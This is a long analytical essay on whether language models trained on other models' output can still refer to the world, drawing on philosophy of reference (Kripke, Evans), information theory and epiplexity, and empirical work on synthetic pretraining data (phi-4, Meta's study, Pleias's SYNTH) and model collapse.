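Next-token prediction gives a model's states the function of predicting text, and success at that depends only on which token comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their argument mainly on later training, in which human raters rank the model's answers by criteria that include factual accuracy. This training favors states that lead to accurate answers. Success now depends on how the world is, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about it. The model doesn't need to be very accurate, just as a nerve cell can have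 the function of detecting edges and sometimes fail. By the same standard, cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to have this function.

They argue more tentatively that, in some restricted subjects, prediction alone may be enough for a model's words to refer to real things. There are far more ways to describe a state of the world than there are states to describe, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the state than by memorizing descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which tracks the board although it was trained only on moves. They limit the claim to restricted subjects because most conversation has nothing like the fixed rules of a game.

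A model trained on another model's text can meet the first condition in the same indirect way, with one more step in the chain. The condition doesn't limit the number of steps, but every step must preserve the information. A summary that leaves out last March's flood, for example, breaks the link to it. The second condition raises a separate difficulty when no person took part in the training.

### When machines also gave the feedback

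Even in the procedure that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, people rank only a sample of answers, and a reward model replaces them during the main training. Developers can also have another model rank the sample. Whether the resulting model still meets the second condition depends on why particular states survived training, as an illustration with three judges shows.

Suppose a model is asked during training how high a river rose last March, and a program grades each answer against the river gauge's log. Training preserves the internal states that lead to the right answer because they carry information about the water. This meets the condition for reference without any human rater, and the case for reference is somewhat stronger than it would be if the raters were people who had never heard of the town.

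Another judge is a language model that is given the residents' letters. Its verdict varies with the letters, and the letters vary with the flood, so the selection still depends indirectly on the world.

The last judge is a language model that relies on memory alone and learned about the town from the same poor summaries as the model in training. It rewards the answer "up to the quay", although the water reached the church steps, and it would have rewarded that answer wherever the flood had stopped. The states are selected because they match the judge's output, so any function they acquire concerns that output and not the flood.

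One could object that the judge's own states acquired the function of tracking facts in its earlier training, and that the judge passes this function on to the model it trains. In the same way, a pupil's beliefs about the Napoleonic Wars are about those wars even if her teacher only marked her essays against a textbook. That seems right, but it helps only where the textbook depends on the wars. A judge that is right about most things because human testimony shaped it can pass on grounded states about those things, but not about last March's flood. Machine feedback therefore meets the second condition for some subjects and not for others, even within the same model.

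A broader objection is that the selection history gets its connection to the world from the human raters. If that disqualifies a model, feedback from other models makes the problem worse, because those models got their standards from people too. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably answer as they do about testimony, that dependence on people explains how a model's states came to be about the world but doesn't settle whether they are. The gauge example suggests a different answer, that not every standard of success has to come from a rater.

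### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) think this line of argument gives models too much credit. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because models work on text that people have already grounded.

Their analysis compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person in a situation *h* consults reliable human writing and interprets it, which yields a set of claims P_human(*h*). Alternatively, the person puts the question to a model and interprets the output, which yields P_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if it contains nothing beyond what the human route supports:

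P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Suppose someone asks what goes into photosynthesis, and the human route yields light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, whereas "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and Floridi and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

The human side of Floridi and colleagues' diagram has an extra arrow, representing experience, that leads from people directly to the world. The model's side has no such arrow. People ground their words by perceiving things, by receiving reliable information about them, and by taking part in a practice in which others can ask them for reasons and hold them to their claims. A model only detects patterns in the resulting text. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which Floridi and colleagues argue is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France. In discussing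 Coelho Mollo and Millière, they concede for the sake of argument that some internal states may track features of the world. They argue that this tracking would still be parasitic on the work people have done, so the model would inherit grounding without possessing it.

This argument is weakest on testimony. Floridi and colleagues accept that documents can give a person a real connection to Paris without a visit, so a model can't be disqualified merely because it works from documents. They would say that the reader belongs to a community of accountable speakers and the model doesn't. That may well matter for whether a model can make an assertion or tell a lie, but it is less clear that it matters for reference. An automatic alert that reads "Water at the quay: 3.1 meters" is about the quay, even though nobody is making a claim at that moment and the software can't give reasons. Floridi and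 colleagues could answer that people set up the alert and people read it. That is true, but it leaves a fairly narrow disagreement. Both sides accept that a text-trained model's words are connected to the world through people, and they differ over whether that connection belongs to the model.

For a chain of models, it matters more whether this kind of connection can be passed on. Floridi and colleagues write that models add nothing to human grounding and can only subtract from it. If so, a second model that learns from the first gets the human content minus whatever the first one lost, plus whatever the first one made up. Their criterion is poorly suited to catching the losses, because every model in the chain could meet it while content was lost. A model might answer "light and carbon dioxide", its successor, trained on that answer, might give only "light", and the next might decline to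 answer. Floridi and colleagues count even a refusal as sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

The criterion catches additions like "soil" only while someone keeps the human benchmark separate from generated text. Once generated text about soil enters the sources people consult and trust, P_human(*h*) may come to include soil too, and the same mistake would count as sound.

### How a name can change its bearer

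In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Gareth Evans found a gap in Kripke's account that bears directly on tangled chains. An earlier form of the name "Madagascar" belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and thought the name referred to the great island off the coast. He presumably intended to use the name as the sailors did, and later speakers who got it from him intended to use it as he did. An unbroken chain of such intentions therefore leads from present-day speakers back to the mainland, yet the name refers to the island.

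Evans argued that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers connect with it. The source of a belief is whatever caused it, even if the belief describes that thing wrongly. If a sailor saw the island through mist and reported mountains that weren't there, the island is still the source of his report. After Marco Polo, nearly everything that people connected with the name "Madagascar" came from the island, through travelers and mapmakers who had dealings with it, so the name came to refer to the island. Evans didn't think dominance depended only on the amount of information, since some information is more central than the rest.

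Kripke, in notes he added to his lectures, explained the case differently, suggesting that speakers' present intention to refer to a particular thing can override their earlier intention to preserve the reference. This works for people who sail to the island and talk about the land in front of them, but it is hard to apply to a model that has only text. Evans's account is easier to apply because one can ask where the information in a text came from without deciding whether its author had intentions.

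### Three names in generated text

The cases below are illustrations, with invented numbers and, apart from the historical figures, invented people and places.

Suppose a model learns about Peano from people's writing, a second model learns from the first one's text, and so on for ten generations. If a model can be a link in the chain that passes on a name, Kripke's account gives no reason to think that ten links are too many. People have passed on the name "Aristotle" for more than two thousand years. The models may gradually lose information about Peano until only his nationality and a date of birth remain, and the date may be wrong, but their text would still be about Peano.

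Confusing two people is more serious than gradually losing detail about one. Suppose that by the fourth generation the only surviving sentence about Peano is Luke's, which credits Peano with Gödel's theorem. Later models fill in the rest of the biography with what they have on the theorem's author, including Gödel's birth in Brünn, studies in Vienna and move to Princeton. On Kripke's account, the tenth model's biography consists of falsehoods about Peano. On Evans's account, it may consist of truths about Gödel under the wrong name, since Gödel is now the source of almost everything in it. Anyone who looked the name up elsewhere would notice the problem at once, but the biography would be consistent with everything available to a model confined to the loop.

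A model might write a biography of Odile Varnham, a hydrologist it has invented, and credit her with designing a river town's flood wall. Other models repeat the story and add a doctorate, a feud with the council and a date of death. After ten generations of models, Varnham may be better documented than the engineers who built the wall. Later models can pass on a name's reference, but this name had none to begin with, so it refers to no one however often they repeat it. People produce such names too. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain a drift in Mercury's path. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist.

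Now suppose a real hydrologist named Odile Varnham lives on another continent, and no training text mentions her. The biography might match her in several details, but it still wouldn't be about her, because the likeness is accidental, as it was with Putnam's ant. If the model instead combined texts about two real engineers, the information would come from real people. But neither is the dominant source, so on Evans's account, the name has no clear bearer.

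Some names that machines make up refer to real things. A model that writes a program may name one of its functions "flood_check", and the name then refers to that function. The software of a sky survey may label a newly detected asteroid before any person has looked at the image. In both cases the thing named exists, and no earlier speaker supplied the name. (Lederman and Mahowald call the question of how a model could refer to new things "the novel reference problem".) People are still involved, because they designed the software and its system of labels, but the cases suggest that a new name needs contact with the thing it names more than it needs a human to choose it.

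Suppose the third name, Aldmouth, belongs to a real river town, and its residents' writing is the first model's only source about it. In each generation, nine tenths of the statements about Aldmouth come from the previous generation's text, and the model invents the rest. After *n* generations, the share of statements that trace back to the residents is 0.9ⁿ. This share first falls below half in the seventh generation, at about 48%, and reaches about 35% in the tenth. If the inventions are all false, most of the tenth model's statements about Aldmouth are false.

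It doesn't follow that the name has stopped referring to Aldmouth. The false statements come from ten separate rounds of invention, and the largest batch, the newest, makes up only 10% of the total. The real town remains a larger source than any one batch until the twenty-second generation, when its share drops to 9.8%. Evans's theory gives no exact threshold, and it is debatable whether a batch of inventions counts as a source at all. But because the errors are scattered, there is no other particular thing for the name to refer to. Also, anyone who complains that the text is full of falsehoods about Aldmouth already assumes that the text is about Aldmouth.

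The outcome is different if the errors have a common origin. Suppose the models take the extra tenth each time from text about Oldmouth, a larger port down the coast, because the names look alike, instead of inventing it. By the tenth generation, about 65% of the statements come from text about Oldmouth, which has been the larger source since the seventh. This is much closer to what happened to "Madagascar". At least in the models' text, "Aldmouth" may now refer to Oldmouth. The share of falsehoods could be the same as before, so to tell whether the name still refers to the same place, one would have to trace where the errors came from as well as count them.

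The people of Aldmouth still use the town's name every day. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans distinguished a name's producers, who know and deal with the thing it names, from its consumers, who get the name from others. Residents are producers. As long as the wider community defers to them, as people defer to experts about beeches, the name keeps referring to the town even if residents write only a tiny fraction of the text that contains it. A closed loop of models that takes in nothing from Aldmouth lacks this protection, so the name's reference could shift.

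Premise 3 is therefore too simple about reference. The tie between a name and its bearer can survive many copies unharmed and then move to another bearer because of one repeated confusion, rather than weakening by a fixed amount with each copy. Continuing contact with people guards against such a shift, but a name can go on referring without it. Preserving reference also doesn't make a text more reliable. A traveler who books a room from the tenth model's description could arrive in the right town and find that the hotel was never built.

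## What a model can learn from another model's output

The tenth description of Aldmouth was full of errors because each model in the chain had invented part of it. A single step is easier to analyze. One model learns from real data and writes new text, and a second model learns only from that text. Even if the first model writes nothing false, there is an information-theoretic limit on how much the second can learn about the world.

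### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let W be the state of the world, D the real data and S the synthetic data. If W shapes D, and D alone shapes S, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

By the data processing inequality, synthetic data S can't carry more information about the world W than the real data D behind it, however the first model works and however much it writes. S depends on W only through D, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from S. D and S together therefore carry exactly I(W;D), the information that D carries alone. Since they must also carry at least as much as S alone, I(W;S) ≤ I(W;D).

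A hypothetical coin illustrates the limit. Its probability of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and both are equally likely at the start. Ten real flips give six heads and four tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With two more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so the chance that the coin's probability of heads is 0.6 is 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

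Now someone fits a model to the ten flips, which makes it print heads 60% of the time, and generates a million flips from it. About 600,000 of them are heads. A learner who knows where these flips came from can work out that six of the ten original flips were heads, but nothing else about the coin, so the probability that 0.6 is correct stays at 69%. Another learner counts the generated flips as real. There are about 200,000 more heads than tails, so the odds in favor of 0.6 become 1.5 to the power of 200,000, a number with more than 35,000 digits. This learner is practically certain of 0.6, though the chance of being wrong is still 31%.

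The same example shows the inequality in bits. Finding out the coin's bias would take one bit. Ten real flips supply about a quarter of that bit on average. A million real flips would supply nearly all of it, but a million flips from a model fitted to ten real ones still supply only about a quarter.

An ordinary language model is trained like the second learner, because the penalty for a wrong prediction doesn't depend on who produced the text. A model trained on the million flips learns to predict heads with a probability of 60%. Someone who remembered that there were only ten real flips would put the probability of heads on the next real flip at 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.4, or about 54%. The overconfidence began when the first model was fitted to so little data, but the million generated flips don't show how few real flips it had.

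The inequality holds only if D includes everything the generating model learned from. A developer may train a small model on text from a much larger one that was trained on most of the public web. The small model can then learn many facts that are missing from the developer's own collection of human text. What it can learn is still limited, but by the larger model's training data. The condition fails altogether if other information about the world affects which outputs are kept, such as a comparison with the river gauge.

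### What computation can add

The data processing inequality ignores how much work it can take to find a fact in data. It comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. For such a learner, the product of two large primes already contains full information about the primes, since only one pair fits. A real computer might need longer than anyone could wait to find that pair, so a list of products with their factors would be very useful to it, even though the list adds no information in Shannon's sense.

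Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory of information around learners with limited computing power. They argue that such a learner can gain usable structure from computation alone. (One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules, without human games.)

Their measure of this structure is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from the problem of compressing a data set X into as few bits as possible. The compressed file has two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data, and the second contains the extra bits needed to pick out the actual version. A longer program may capture more patterns and so shorten the second part. The program must also run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes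 the total expected length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average length of the second part. Epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the length of the second part that goes with it. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with a given computing budget can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that learner.

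A string of fair coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes all there is to learn about it and the rest is chance. The string 010101… also has almost none, because a very short program describes it completely. The million generated flips have almost none either, because "heads 60% of the time" describes their whole pattern.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information a network learns during training. The simpler of their two methods tracks the network's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, over the training data. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over 1,000 tokens, the area would be 1,000 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for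 a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

The more rigorous method trains a student network on tokens generated by a teacher network, and adds up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each step. It typically takes two to ten times as long as the simple method. The simple method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order, so comparisons between data sets are more trustworthy than any single estimate.

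One of the experiments used cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Only 256 such rules exist. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The data set for this task held 100 million tokens. They compared three rules:

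| Rule | What the loss does during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling as computing power increases | Medium | High |

In Shannon's theory, rules 15, 30 and 54 look the same, because the first row and the rule fully determine the final row. For a model with limited computing power, they are very different. Rule 15 produces only a repeating pattern, while rule 30 produces what is effectively noise to such a model. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and a model can improve its predictions by learning how these shapes behave.

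A follow-up with rule 54 shows that some of this structure only substitutes for computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained another model that could write out the intermediate rows. Once it had enough computing power, its estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the model had switched to applying the short rule step by step and no longer needed what it had learned about the shapes.

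Structure of this kind can still be useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on complex rules, such as rule 54, helped models with later tasks more than training on other rules did. They also trained some models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Putting the position first forces a model to work backwards, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

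None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, which limits how much information about the world S can contain, while epiplexity measures how much of S a limited learner can use. Epiplexity is defined only in terms of the data set and the computing budget, without reference to W, so a long, carefully plotted novel about an invented river town could have as much epiplexity as the letters of real residents. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be relevant to any particular task.

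### Consequences of known facts and new facts

These two results suggest that a model can work out what known facts imply and write the implications down as synthetic data for another model to learn from, but that it can't discover new contingent facts this way. Contingent facts here are those that could have been different while all of the model's data stayed the same.

For example, one resident of the river town might write that the gauge read 4.2 meters last March, and another that the baker's cellar floods whenever the gauge passes 3.5. Neither mentions that the cellar flooded last March, but the two statements together imply it. A model that combines the letters and writes "The baker's cellar flooded in March" may help the next model a great deal, particularly if that model would never have connected them. The fact was already in the letters, so the inequality holds. But reasoning about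 the letters can't reveal whether the baker moved out in April, because the letters from March would be the same either way.

Almost all of mathematics can be worked out by reasoning, since theorems follow from axioms, but historical dates and people's addresses almost never can. Many other statements can be inferred, but not with certainty. For example, a model might guess from the letters that the baker lost some flour, which is reasonable but uncertain. If it wrote the guess into a thousand stories, the guess would be no more likely to be true, but a model trained on those stories might treat it as well established.

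Premise 3, that data made by a model does not itself add a tie to the world, therefore holds for contingent facts as long as no outside information gets in. But text written by a model can help a learner make better use of the ties it already has. If this is right, models trained mainly on synthetic text should do well at tasks where they can work out the answer, and worse at recalling facts that the text left out.

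### Strong reasoning and weak recall in phi-4

Microsoft's phi models were an early test of training heavily on synthetic data. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes how researchers used 20,000 selected topics to generate about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like data on common sense and general knowledge for phi-1.5. The only non-synthetic training data was 6 billion tokens of filtered computer code. The researchers also included samples of web text in the prompts to make the results more varied, so the synthetic text drew on people's writing as well as the list of topics.

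*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger successor with 14 billion parameters. Synthetic text made up 40% of its pretraining data, and web pages reworded by a model made up another 15%. The rest was ordinary web text (15%), books, academic papers and similar sources (10%), and code, some of it synthetic (20%). The 40% came from only about 290 billion unique tokens, so the model went through them nearly 14 times.

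The human seeds for phi-4 came from a wider range of sources, including passages from web pages, books and code repositories, and a large set of questions from websites and forums. The researchers had a model answer each question several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. They found that questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones, and that small errors in a seed could badly damage the text made from it.

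Phi-4 fits the predicted pattern well. It outscored its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. But on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, it scored 3.0 to GPT-4o's 39.4. Phi-4 probably did not get its math scores by memorizing leaked test questions, because it also beat much larger models on American school math competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected all the training data.

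A student that outscores its teacher doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the inequality limits information about the world and these tests mostly measure reasoning. The student also had help from outside the teacher's text. After supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 scored 47.3 on GPQA, below GPT-4o. A round of preference tuning that used mathematics, coding and other questions with known answers then raised its score to 53.6. A second round, with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 56.1.

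The SimpleQA score is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdin and colleagues deliberately trained phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, which made it invent fewer facts but lowered its score. Before this training, it scored higher than Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size that scored 5.4. Model size also affects the score. Microsoft's earlier phi-3, with 14 billion parameters and more web text in its training, scored only 7.6, while a Llama model with 70 billion scored 20.9. Much of the gap between phi-4 and GPT-4o may therefore not come from synthetic data.

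An experiment from the same report gives a fairer comparison. The researchers trained two models of 13 billion parameters without any ordinary web text. One learned only from synthetic text, and the other from equal shares of synthetic text and reworded web pages. The table gives their scores in points above or below phi-3:

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | TriviaQA (trivia questions) |
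|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half reworded web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

All three models are nearly the same size, so size can't explain these results. Reworded web pages contain facts that people wrote down, and adding them cut the loss on trivia by about half without hurting mathematics or programming. Ordinary web text helped even more with facts but hurt mathematics. In smaller trial runs, a model trained on a mixture of synthetic and filtered web text scored 9.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 4.7 points lower on MATH than one trained on a mixture that used synthetic text in place of the web text.

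These comparisons don't show that synthetic text is generally bad at conveying facts. Microsoft designed its synthetic text to teach reasoning, so the text may have contained fewer of the facts needed to answer trivia questions. A developer with a source of facts could write synthetic text that is full of them.

### Reworded pages and generated textbooks

The phi experiments measured success with tests, while *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led from Meta, measured how well models predict unseen human writing from many fields. Its researchers trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as human data. For the main comparison, a small model from Mistral produced three kinds of synthetic text: Common Crawl pages rewritten in an encyclopedic style, others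 rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from outlines based on Common Crawl. The textbook chapters therefore drew on far less human material than the rewritten pages did.

To compare the data sets at different scales, the researchers fitted a curve to the results for models of one size:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

L is the loss on unseen human text, and D here is the number of training tokens. B, β and E are estimated separately for each data set. As D grows, the first term shrinks and the loss approaches E. The researchers fitted the curve to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and it predicted the results at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

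Reworded pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, but a mixture of one third reworded pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of reworded text settled at around 30%. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. In smaller runs, the best share of textbooks was often under 5%.

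That order fits the account based on information, since the text with the most human content did best. So does the result of a further test, in which the researchers replaced the Mistral model with Llama models of different sizes and used each one to reword the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse for the encyclopedic style. We would expect this if the page supplies the facts and the rewording model only needs to be good enough to preserve them. If the rewording model's own knowledge were the main source of value, the largest model should have had an advantage.

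Other explanations are possible. A model trained on textbooks may score badly because their style differs from most of the writing in the test, even if it has learned the same facts. The human pages were also unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewording may come from removing junk, which a developer could do without generating any text. The researchers compare their encyclopedic rewording to "an aggressive data filtering or quality enhancement step".

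The study's projections favor textbooks more than its measurements do. Curves that also account for model size predict that, with unlimited data and model size, a model trained only on textbooks would reach a lower loss than one trained only on web pages. This prediction extrapolates very far from models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it deserves much less weight than the measured results. The study also covers only one round of generation, so it doesn't show what happens when later models learn from these models' output.

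### A model trained only on synthetic text

Reworded pages and textbooks helped most when mixed with human text. One of the best-documented recent attempts to train a model without human text is Baguettotron, a 321-million-parameter model from the French developer Pleias. *SYNTH* (2025) describes how Pleias trained Baguettotron and a smaller model, Monad, with 56 million parameters, only on its SYNTH data set. The European Open Source AI Index records that the weights and data are public, but found no training code or peer-reviewed paper. Outsiders can therefore inspect the training data more easily than they can repeat the training.

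The main human seed was a list of 50,000 "vital" Wikipedia articles, which volunteers selected over two decades as the topics every encyclopedia should cover. Pleias added more specialized topics in fields such as law and chemistry. For arithmetic, it started with about 3,000 formal exercises and randomly changed the numbers. The whole data set contains about 75 billion tokens, according to a copy of its description on the site AlphaNeural.

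Most of that text consists of questions with reasoning and answers. The generating models often had information that the trained model would not see directly, such as a Wikipedia passage or the correct result of a calculation. They then wrote reasoning that reached the answer as if they didn't already have it, which Pleias calls "backreasoning". In some parts of the data set, formal checks or a model acting as judge removed bad examples. Pleias found that removing bad reasoning generally improved results even though it left less data.

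A model can write many different explanations of one exercise, and each may help a small model learn the method. It can also ask about the same Wikipedia fact in many ways, which makes the fact easier for the small model to remember. But if the generating model's only source is a passage about a battle that leaves out the date, it can't supply the date without making one up, however many questions it writes.

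Pleias reports that Baguettotron was the best model of its size on three common tests, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HotPotQA (which Pleias used to test retrieval). It trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens, which Pleias says is 10 to 50 times less data than models with similar or lower scores used. These are the developer's own results, and they compare only very small models. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that a model must train directly on human text to learn anything useful.

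The results are less informative about how reliably such a model recalls facts. Pleias designed part of SYNTH to teach the contents of its Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't have the gap that Microsoft's reasoning texts may have had. Even so, according to the description of Monad on AlphaNeural, "in this size range hallucinations have to be expected". A model with 56 million parameters can store very little of an encyclopedia, and it would probably make up facts even if it had trained on the original articles. SYNTH also includes exercises that give the model a question with sources and require it to answer from them. A model that does these well can use facts it never memorized if someone supplies a current document.

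Pleias claims that covering more tasks and sources solves most of the problems called model collapse. Its experiment can't establish this because it tested only one step from existing models to a new one. The models that generated SYNTH had not been trained on Baguettotron's output.

A model trained only on synthetic text can still draw on human experience. People wrote and selected the Wikipedia articles, and the models that generated SYNTH had learned from human writing. If historians had dated a battle in one of the vital articles differently, the article would probably have been different, and so would many of Baguettotron's training examples. By the test from the start of the report, the model therefore has contact with the battle's date through people. By contrast, it could have learned of last March's flood in a river town too small for the list of vital articles only if one of the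 generating models had learned of it and its output happened to mention it.

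## What is lost when models train on models repeatedly

Baguettotron learned from models whose own training had included human text. If its output were used to train another model, and that model's output to train the next, mistakes and omissions could build up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

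### How rare facts disappear

A model that reproduces facts at the same average rate as the letters it learned from can still leave out a rare one by chance. In the earlier example of the old mill's cellar, if three of the residents' 1,000 letters mention the cellar and the model writes 1,000 new ones, there is about a 5% chance that none of the new letters mentions it. When each model learns only from the previous model's letters, a fact lost this way never returns.

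If one new letter mentions the cellar instead of three, the next model treats one in 1,000 as the true rate. Nothing pulls the number back toward three, because the original letters are no longer in the training data. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that the number has hit zero at some point:

| Mentions in the original letters | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
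|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that each mention leaves a random number of copies in the next set, one on average. They hardly depend on the total number of letters, provided that each model writes as many letters as it read. A fact mentioned three times among a million letters is about as likely to be lost as one mentioned three times among a thousand.

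If the chain continues long enough, every letter will be a copy of the same one. Shumailov and colleagues show that this is certain in such an idealized process, and that an item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

A real language model gives every possible sentence some probability instead of copying frequencies exactly, so it could still mention the cellar after the last letter about it had gone. But that would be a guess, and the model might just as easily write about an attic that the mill never had. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two sources of error that remain even with unlimited data and can add falsehoods as well as remove facts. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

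### An early experiment with a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and had it continue each passage of 64 tokens with 64 more. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered OPT's perplexity from 115 to 34. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original text, and the researchers describe them as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In the other version, each generation also trained on a random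 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The model was very small, and the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favors common wording. This probably reduced variety faster than ordinary random sampling would have. But they also used real text to choose the base model for later generations, which they say may have made the decline look milder.

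### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether OPT collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall roughly into three groups:

| What gets worse | A model has collapsed if... |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | the error rises sharply; it rises at all; or it rises without limit over the generations |
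| The range of what the model produces | variety shrinks toward nothing; whole types of data vanish or blur together; rare cases vanish; or the model produces things unlike anything in the real data |
| The value of more data | error no longer falls with the amount of data in the way it does for real data |

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of the OPT study shows perplexity rising at first and then settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the error did not grow without limit. The later models mostly produced text that was likely under the original model, but they occasionally produced passages that the original never would have, which counts as collapse under the definition that concerns such passages.

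Two teams interpreted the same graph differently. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of image generators on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took the leveling off as support for the view that accumulating data avoids collapse.

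The definitions about rare cases and invented material matter most for whether a model still represents the world accurately. Average error is a poor guide to either. The mill's cellar takes up a few words in a thousand letters, so a model could lose it completely with almost no change in its average error.

### Replacing old data and keeping it

In the OPT chain without original text, each generation's data replaced the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that new text on the web is usually added to the old text, so they compared replacing data with accumulating it.

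"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" reports experiments with small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated stories to train the next. When these replaced the earlier stories, the error on the original stories rose over the generations. When they were added to the earlier stories, the error stayed the same or fell. Because adding stories also gave the models more training data, the researchers tried replacing the old stories with sets of new ones as large as the accumulated data. The error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories in the training data accounted for part of the difference.

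GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The experiment shows that keeping a fixed set of reference data can preserve whatever is in that set, whether or not a person wrote it.

The same comparison gave slightly different results for other kinds of data. For models that generate the shapes of drug molecules, most of the damage from replacing the data occurred in the first generation, while accumulating data kept the error roughly constant. Models that generated faces eventually produced a single face when their training data was replaced. When data accumulated, their error still rose slowly, and the faces continued to differ in major ways, such as gender, but not in minor ones, such as glasses.

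Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Suppose the first fit has an average squared error of 1. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds another error of the same size, so the total after *n* generations is *n*. If batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/*n* of the data in generation *n*. It therefore shifts the fit by only 1/*n* as much, which adds 1/*n*² to the squared error:

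1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The total never exceeds 1.64, even though the original data becomes a vanishing share of the whole. If developers instead discard the old data but generate a batch *n* times as large in generation *n*, each generation adds 1/*n*, and that sum has no limit:

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger batches | Accumulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
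| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

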